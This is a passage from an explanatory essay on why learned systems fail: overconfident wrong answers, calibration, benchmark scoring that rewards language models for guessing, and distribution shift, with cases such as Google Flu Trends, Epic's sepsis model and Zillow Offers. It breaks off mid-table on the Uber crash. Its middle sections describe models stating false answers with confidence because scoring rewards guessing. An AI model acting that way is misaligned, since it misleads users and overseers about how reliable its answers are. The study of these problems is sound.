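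Researchers can also misjudge what is easy for people. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that had treated short statements about who kissed, hugged or greeted whom as a simple test of language comprehension. The original study reported that people were about 90% accurate. In the new experiment, people scored 85% when they could reread the statements and 73% when they could not. GPT-5 and the older reasoning model o1-mini did better than people in both conditions.

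People and some of the weaker models also made mistakes on the same kinds of question. For example, the test counted it as an error to assume that John hugged Mary back if Mary hugged John, though that assumption is natural. Human judges thought that 191 of 840 longer model answers that the original researchers had marked wrong were correct. Some apparent failures on easy questions were therefore due to flaws in the test.

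Human performance on long tasks is uneven as well. Mineault and colleagues divide the task length completed 80% of the time by the length completed half the time, and get about 0.2 for leading models and 0.04 for people. A model that completes half of its 16-hour tasks would therefore complete 80% of tasks lasting about three hours, while people who complete half of their 16-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about 40 minutes. Mineault and colleagues see this as a human strength, because people's success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. But it also makes task length a weaker predictor of whether a person will complete a task. Some of the slower decline may come from differences in skill between people.

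Even so, human difficulty is not a safe guide for overseers. A calculator has a short list of operations, and its users can learn which requests fall outside it. A language model accepts almost any request, so its users tend to decide which answers to check by their own sense of what is hard. In the Spelling Bee puzzles, someone who looked for omissions only among rare words would not have checked for "data".

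## Why are wrong answers given with high confidence?

Learned systems often give wrong answers with high confidence, so someone who can't tell from a question whether a model will get it right can't rely on the model's confidence either. This overconfidence comes partly from how the systems calculate confidence and partly from what their developers reward.

### Where confidence comes from

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer. The scores can be any numbers, so most neural networks turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

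probability of an answer = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the answers

Here exp(*x*) is 2.718... raised to the power *x*. The highest of these probabilities usually serves as the network's confidence. With only two possible answers, confidence depends on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50% confidence, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%, even if none of its possible answers is right. If its only answers are "cow" and "camel", it will divide 100% between them for a photograph of a bus.

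Language models use a function called softmax to assign a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities measure how likely text is to come next, which differs from how likely a statement is to be true. For example, a model may split its probability among many wordings of the same right answer, so that each wording gets a low probability. Most chatbot users never see these numbers. They see the tone of the text or, if they ask for one, a percentage that the model generates in the same way as the rest of its answer.

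*I-CALM* (2026) reports that researchers who compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence found both agreement and gaps. An answer's tone can also mislead. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this training among the causes of overconfidence because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

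### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are right, that group has no gap, and the expected calibration error is 0.05.

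Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it can be poor even when calibration is perfect. A model that is right 79% of the time and always gives 79% confidence has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Another model might give 99% confidence for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. It would be badly calibrated, but an overseer who noticed the pattern could find every error. Good calibration therefore helps mainly with rate predictability, and good discrimination with location predictability.

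Concern about calibration in neural networks grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported results for networks that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. A 110-layer network had a calibration error of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for an older five-layer design.

The usual training loss may explain part of the difference. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so raising that probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right. Once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, further training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident. In one training run, this late stage made the probabilities worse but reduced the share of wrong answers on new images from 29% to 27%, so a developer who cared mainly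 about accuracy would have had a reason to continue.

Guo and colleagues also found a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen with held-out examples. In a two-class model, dividing by 2 halves a score gap of 2, which lowers confidence from 88% to 73%. The method cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013. But the network still gives the same answers, including the wrong ones. With two classes, the ranking of answers by confidence also stays the same, so discrimination doesn't improve.

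The 2017 result does not hold for better networks in general. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less under distribution shift than that of earlier models.

### Confidence far from the training data

Temperature scaling relies on held-out examples that resemble the inputs the network will receive. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of network can approach 100% confidence on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

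A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores follow a linear formula. The regions are convex, so a straight line leading away from the origin (the input whose values are all zero) can never re-enter a region it has left. Because the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there, in almost every direction, the gap between the two highest scores grows at a constant rate, so the confidence that softmax computes from the scores keeps rising.

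In a two-class model whose score gap is proportional to distance, the numbers would be:

| Distance from the origin | Score gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | over 99.99% |

If all the training data lie within a distance of 1, the higher figures come entirely from extending a trend. Dividing the scores by 5 would only move the problem farther from the data, because the model would reach the same confidence at a distance of 25.

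The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on images. One network had learned to sort photographs into ten classes, so its confidence in its top choice could not fall below 10%. Its confidence averaged 95% on new photographs of those classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 82.5% on noise. The researchers could also adjust the noise until confidence was almost 100%. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 46% on unadjusted noise, so the size of the problem varies.

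The researchers then trained networks to give low confidence on noise. For the ten-class network, average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on its normal task. But it stayed at 76% on photographs of 100 other kinds of object, which resembled the training data more closely. Many unfamiliar inputs in real use probably would too.

Some learned classifiers become less confident on inputs far from their training data. A radial basis function network, for example, calculates its scores from an input's distance to each training example. When the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, and softmax gives each answer about the same probability.

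Distance also does not explain every confident mistake. A classifier that relies on backgrounds may give "camel" a very high score for an ordinary photograph of a cow on sand.

### Why language models guess

Language models could avoid many false statements by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that two stages of development discourage this answer.

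In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays are arbitrary. Under simplifying assumptions, a well-calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

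A well-calibrated model can still state wrong answers with confidence. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are reasonable, but to produce a sentence the model must pick one date, and the sentence may state it as fact. The user never sees the other 364 possibilities. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

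In the second stage, developers train the model to be more useful and could teach it to decline to answer. But most tests used to compare models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of success. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four other prominent tests. It adds that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess can earn points.

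The proposed remedy is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and say so in the question. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
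| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They added a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%. A ranking based only on right answers would have favoured the version that made three times as many errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, there was no reason to decline, so the safeguard instead chose the better of the two answers.

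### Are incentives the main cause?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model has no mechanism for withholding an answer, because it must always produce more text. On this view, rewards can change the style of its output but can't make it abstain. The objection is weak as it stands, because "I don't know" is also text that a model can produce. In the 2026 experiment, models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose.

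The models still did not decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the stakes in the question was not enough to correct their overconfidence. Changing the reward during training may work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

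These experiments show that scoring rules can discourage caution, but they don't show how much of today's overconfidence those rules caused. Training on human ratings is another plausible cause. The argument also doesn't explain the overconfidence of image classifiers, which usually can't decline to answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, maintains that models can avoid hallucinations (plausible false statements) by abstaining, even though some questions will always be unanswerable. But to abstain only where necessary, a model needs confidence levels that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If its confidence were the same for both, any rule based on it would be as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify how sure a model should be before it answers, and that the scoring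 in their paper ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### Stated confidence in eleven models

For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state the probability that their answers were right. They used a new test, LifeEval, and five existing tests covering true-or-false trivia, science, logic, reading comprehension and the detection of false answers. Average confidence was 88%, while 79% of the answers were right.

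This average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on the logic questions, where they got only 59% right, but most models were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise when confidence changes too little with difficulty, leaving it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

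LifeEval was designed to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then predicts the age at death. It also states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the actual probability was under 10%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 81% and 92%.

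On this test, five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better than six chat models. Their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and the correlation between their confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. The extra reasoning may not fully explain the difference, because some of the chat models were also older or smaller. The high correlation also may not carry over to factual questions. Anyone can see that a LifeEval question with a 20-year margin is easier than one with a 1-year margin, but a question about an obscure birthday has no such clue to its difficulty.

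The researchers excluded 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", so the models may look slightly more confident than they were. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

### Coherent explanations for wrong answers

Without a reliable percentage, an overseer might judge whether a model's explanation makes sense. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested how well explanations reveal errors on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem also had a version with an added passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Akimitsu gave both versions to 38 models, with and without a request for an explanation, and made each request five times. Another model graded the 45,402 usable responses.

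The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by about as much as the other models' did.

When Akimitsu asked models to explain their answers, accuracy fell from 62% without the passage to 49% with it, but the share of responses whose answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 86% to 85%. A reader who checked whether the answer followed from the reasoning would therefore have missed most of the added errors. Repeating the question would not reliably have exposed them either, because the models' answers were about as stable with the passage as without it. Models with no reasoning mode were slightly more consistent with the passage, even though they were less accurate.

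The paper offers only weak evidence that the models also became more confident, though its title suggests they did. Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, which measures confidence only indirectly. On average, they rated the versions with the passage about 0.2 points easier, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071).

There is better evidence that the ratings poorly predict where the passage lowers accuracy. It lowered accuracy by 18 points on the problems that models rated easiest and by 6 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because, even without the passage, models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems, compared with 14% of the easiest-rated, and accuracy on those problems could not fall any further. Even so, an overseer who checked only the problems a model rated hard would have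 missed many of the added errors.

### Range checks and error codes

Conventional programs usually have no general measure of doubt. A billing program that adds up the wrong items prints the wrong total just as it would print a correct one, and the Therac-25 displayed a tiny dose after delivering a massive one.

Programmers can check for particular problems. A range check rejects values outside set limits, such as a negative weight, and an error code can tell an engineer which check failed. A correctly written check catches every value it covers, but it misses problems its programmer did not consider. A confidence score, by contrast, comes with every answer, even for inputs that nobody anticipated, but it may be high when the answer is wrong.

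Developers can also put written checks around a learned model, for instance to reject a medicine dose above a safe maximum or a date that does not exist. These checks work well for errors that break a rule, but they would not have caught any of the three wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, because all three were real dates.

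## What happens to a deployed model when the world changes?

Developers often freeze a model's weights before release, so the model stays the same while the world changes. Hospitals admit different patients, people type different searches, and house prices move. The model may then make more mistakes than it did in testing. Conventional software can fail this way too, as it did when the Ariane 5 rocket flew a new trajectory with code from Ariane 4.

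### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe a model's data with the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the right answer or outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, classifies shifts in the data by which part of this distribution changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example in a hospital |
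|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, P(X) | The outcomes to expect for a given input, P(Y given X) | More elderly patients arrive, but patients of any given age are as likely to be ill as before |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is, P(Y) | What cases with a given outcome look like, P(X given Y) | A disease becomes rarer, but people who have it show the same symptoms |
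| Concept drift | The outcomes to expect for a given input, P(Y given X) | How often each input occurs, P(X) | Fevers are as common as before, but a new virus now causes most of them |

A vision model trained on daytime images and used at night undergoes covariate shift, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). In an example from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a language model trained before 2023 may answer that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami. This fits the definition of concept drift because the right answer to the same question has changed.

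Real changes often combine these kinds, and the definitions overlap. If a disease becomes ten times rarer, a patient with the same symptoms is less likely to have it, so label shift also changes P(Y given X). *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models cope with change over time, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(Y given X), whether or not the inputs change too.

Covariate shift changes only P(x) in the failure-rate formula, but concept drift changes F(x), because an answer that used to be right is now wrong. Rerunning the original test won't detect either change, because its inputs and answers all date from before it happened.

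### Why nothing raises an alarm

A model computes an output from any input in the right format, so a change in the world usually produces no error message. A risk score still falls between 0 and 100, and a predicted house price still looks plausible. A model's confidence score is a poor warning, because it can be very high for inputs unlike the training data.

The errors become visible only when somebody compares the outputs with what happened. Nobody can fully check a six-month price forecast until the six months have passed. Some outcomes never become known. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a hospital that treats a patient after an alert cannot observe what would have happened without treatment.

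A change in how common a condition is can make alerts much less trustworthy even if the detector works exactly as before. Suppose a detector catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without the condition. The share of its alerts that are right is

0.80 × *p* ÷ (0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the prevalence, the share of people who have the condition.

| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
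|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 8 |
| False alerts | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 64% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 94.9% |

A doctor who had learned to trust the alerts at 10% prevalence would be misled by six out of seven of them at 1%. Two common measures would make the change look like an improvement. The number of alerts falls by more than half, from 125 to about 58, and overall accuracy rises slightly, because more people are now healthy and the detector is usually right about healthy people.

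### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict the reports of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically appeared about two weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examines why its estimates went wrong.

The developers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance, or because people search for them in winter. The developers removed some of these by hand, including terms about high-school basketball. In 2009, a new strain of H1N1 flu spread outside the usual season, and the model missed it completely. Google updated the model that year.

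The new version instead overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season and reached more than double the CDC's figure the following season.

The most common explanation for the errors was that alarming news about flu had led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues doubt that this fully explains them, because they lasted for more than two years and the same version of the model had handled earlier media panics. They suspect changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both features could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. If so, Google's changes to its search engine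 caused concept drift in its own flu model.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. Lazer and colleagues used another Google tool to find searches that followed similar patterns. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold correlated closely with the model's errors.

Unlike the operators of many deployed models, Google could check its Flu Trends estimates against CDC figures within weeks. The model's average error was 56% larger than that of a simple projection from past CDC reports and the time of year. One week's error also helped to predict the next week's. Combining the search data with CDC reports gave an average error 25% lower than the CDC projection alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Google could have corrected much of the error by regularly recalibrating the model against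 the CDC's figures.

The overestimates had gone on for about a year and a half before the journal *Nature* drew wide attention to them in February 2013. Google announced changes that October, but the title of a follow-up evaluation of the next season, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, suggests the changes did not solve the problem.

### The Epic sepsis model before COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

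*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83 (*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

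The model gave alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so it rarely found cases that clinicians had missed.

This poor result does not show that the model had got worse over time. Part of the gap came from a disagreement over how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. This shortcut is similar to the chest drain in the collapsed-lung detector.

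The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published tests found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital could therefore face a distribution shift on the day it installed the model, even if nothing there had changed.

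### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

A clearer change came in spring 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
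| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. The actual share was 21% because the number of alerts also rose by 43%.

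Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the chair of the committee that made this decision, calls the alerts spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

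That would be concept drift, but neither publication measures how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections. Some of the trouble may therefore have come from the hospital's procedures and workload when the model had correctly identified very ill patients.

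In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust with their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site.

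The sites still differed considerably. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at scores of 14 or more, and Emory Healthcare at 37 or more. At these thresholds, 13% of Michigan's alerts and 25% of Emory's were correct. Michigan's figure was lower because the model wrongly flagged 17% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 6% at Emory. Prevalence does not explain the gap, since sepsis was slightly more common among the Michigan patients in the analysis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alerts than it expected.

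Many hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, four years after the critical Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, while 95 used the second for live predictions.

### Zillow Offers

The pandemic also upset forecasts of house prices. When it began, the property website Zillow and the data company CoreLogic both predicted that US house prices would fall, but prices kept rising, as Fortune (2021) reported.

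Since 2018, Zillow's Zillow Offers business had bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them, so it had to predict prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its average result within 2% of breaking even. On a call with investors in November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) reported a gain of 5.76% per home for the second quarter and expected a loss of 5–7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 house, that is a swing from a gain of about $23,000 to a loss of $20,000–28,000. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said its price forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by more than the company had modeled as possible.

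The second-quarter gain was a warning because it was almost three times the largest gain or loss Zillow's target allowed, but a forecasting error that makes money is less likely to worry anyone. In the third quarter, the company bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

Zillow found the losses when it valued its unsold houses for its accounts. It confirmed a pause in new purchases on 18 October and announced on 2 November that it would close the business. In its results for the quarter, Zillow Group (2021) reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy. Because the outcome of each prediction was delayed, the company had committed to thousands of purchases before it had results from earlier ones.

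Besides its forecasting problems, Zillow had too few workers to renovate its houses quickly. It gave limited capacity as the main reason its home sales had brought in less revenue than planned. Longer waits for repairs also require forecasting prices further ahead, which tends to be less accurate.

Investors who are suing Zillow blame its managers as well. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), they allege that Zillow, trying to catch up with competitors, started a programme called "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. They also allege that Zillow cut the rates it paid contractors, who then took on less work. The court has not ruled on whether these allegations are true. The US Supreme Court's *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy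 Jaeger* (2026) docket records that on 5 October 2026 it declined to hear Zillow's appeal. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

If managers did raise some offers by as much as 7%, the increase on those houses could be as large as the loss Zillow expected per home. The company's losses are therefore a poor measure of how wrong its algorithm was.

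Even an algorithm with no average bias could lose money in this business. If half its offers are 5% too high, half are 5% too low, and owners accept only the high ones, the company overpays for every house it buys. Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer, so this kind of selection could have mattered.

### How regular is the loss of accuracy?

Famous failures give a one-sided picture, because a model that loses a little accuracy each year rarely makes the news. Experiments with many models suggest that the average effect of a shift in the data is often quite regular.

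Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by following the original collection methods. Small differences in how researchers rebuilt test sets of this kind substantially changed models' accuracy. But models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, and the relationship was almost perfectly regular.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern in a wider range of shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on data like its training data and on data from a different source. They then converted both accuracies with the probit function, which gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that percentage of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. When they plotted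 one converted accuracy against the other, the models lay close to a straight line for many of the shifts.

In a constructed example, suppose a shift lowers every model's converted accuracy by 0.5:

| Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|
| 70% | 51% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 99% | 97% |

For 219 models tested on the old and new ImageNet photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in converted accuracy. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it accounted for 98.4%. Simple older methods followed the same lines as neural networks, and changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along a line rather than off it.

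An overseer could use such a line to estimate a new model's failure rate after a shift. But someone must first label some of the new data and test several models on it, because the line differs between shifts. The line also can't be used to predict which cases will go wrong, since it describes only average accuracy. Each of these experiments compares two fixed datasets, so they don't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the data changes.

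Some shifts do not follow the pattern. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of tissue, then tested them on images from a hospital that had not supplied any training data. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were between 50% and 95% accurate on images from the new one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. They attribute the shift mainly to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. Accuracy on ordinary photographs with added random noise did not follow the pattern either. For photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among the others.

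Later work includes more exceptions. Yang and Park's city models had similar losses but very different accuracy on mixed angles. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes research by Levin and colleagues on programs that detect when students are "gaming" educational software. Newer detectors had more trouble with recent data than older ones based on decision trees, so an overseer cannot assume that a more modern method will stay reliable longer.

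The regular pattern is also compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that copies of one classifier with almost identical scores differed much more on pixelated images. A line can fit well across models with accuracy from poor to excellent but be little help in choosing between two that score 75.9% and 76.0%. Developers often face such close choices because they tend to compare only their best candidates.

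### What drift monitors can and cannot detect

A drift monitor compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no outcome data to track the model's inputs, such as patients' ages, or its outputs, such as the share of patients who get an alert. At the 24 hospitals, that share stayed at 9–10% for eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and then reached 15% within two weeks. A simple monitor could have reported the change at about the time nurses were beginning to notice it.

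But the same change in the number of alerts can have very different causes. Suppose the detector from the earlier example used to flag 125 people in every 1,000 and now flags about 58. The condition's prevalence may have fallen from 10% to 1%. Or the condition may be as common as before but look different, so that the detector catches only 12.5% of cases.

| Per 1,000 people | The condition is rarer | The detector misses more cases |
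|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 10 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 8 | 12.5 |
| False alerts | 49.5 | 45 |
| Total alerts | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 87.5 |

The detector raises the same number of alerts whether the condition has become rarer, which is mostly harmless, or the detector has started missing most cases, which is a disaster. Checking whether the alerts are right could mislead an overseer, because 22% are right when the detector misses most cases and only 14% when the condition is rarer. The overseer also needs to check some of the people the detector did not flag. A sample of 100 of them would include about nine missed cases if the detector were failing, and probably none if the condition had become rare.

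Pure concept drift is even harder to detect without outcomes. If the inputs have not changed, a fixed model's outputs will not change either, so a monitor that tracks only inputs and outputs will miss the drift. Conversely, a monitor may report a real change in the inputs, such as a new brand of scanner, that does not affect the model's accuracy.

Even when outcomes are known, finding what has changed takes several steps. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that standard tests for comparing two sets of data cannot directly test for concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It recommends first testing whether outcomes have become more or less common. If they have not, a monitor can test for concept drift by comparing inputs and outcomes together. Another method compares the inputs separately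 for each outcome, but it needs enough labelled cases of each outcome, which can take a long time to collect for a rare disease.

Hospitals can get answers sooner by using substitutes, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Substitutes can be wrong, as the dispute over billing codes for sepsis shows, and they can also drift. Finlayson and colleagues note that after US hospitals' payments for sepsis changed relative to those for other causes of death, recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose measurably. A monitor that relied on those records could have reported a change in recording practices as a change in the disease.

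Some shifts are predictable because they result from people's decisions. Finlayson and colleagues list causes such as a new blood test, a different coding system for diagnoses, or a routine software update that redefines one of a model's inputs. They recommend that the committee responsible for a hospital's AI systems be told about such changes and check the affected models. For a new setting, they suggest running a model with its outputs hidden from clinicians until the hospital has compared those outputs with real outcomes. Neither precaution would have warned of a new virus, so they also want clinicians to have an easy way to report a model whose predictions no longer match their judgement.

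## How do learned systems fail when they drive vehicles or act on computers?

A self-driving car acts on its own predictions many times a second, usually before anyone can check them, whereas doctors can ignore a hospital alert and the hospital can switch it off. In the car, learned models identify objects and predict where they will go, while hand-written rules largely determine how the car responds, so a mistake that starts in one part can become dangerous in another.

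### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It used the label to assign the object a likely goal, which for a vehicle was usually to stay in its lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, a rule made the software ignore the earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

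| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
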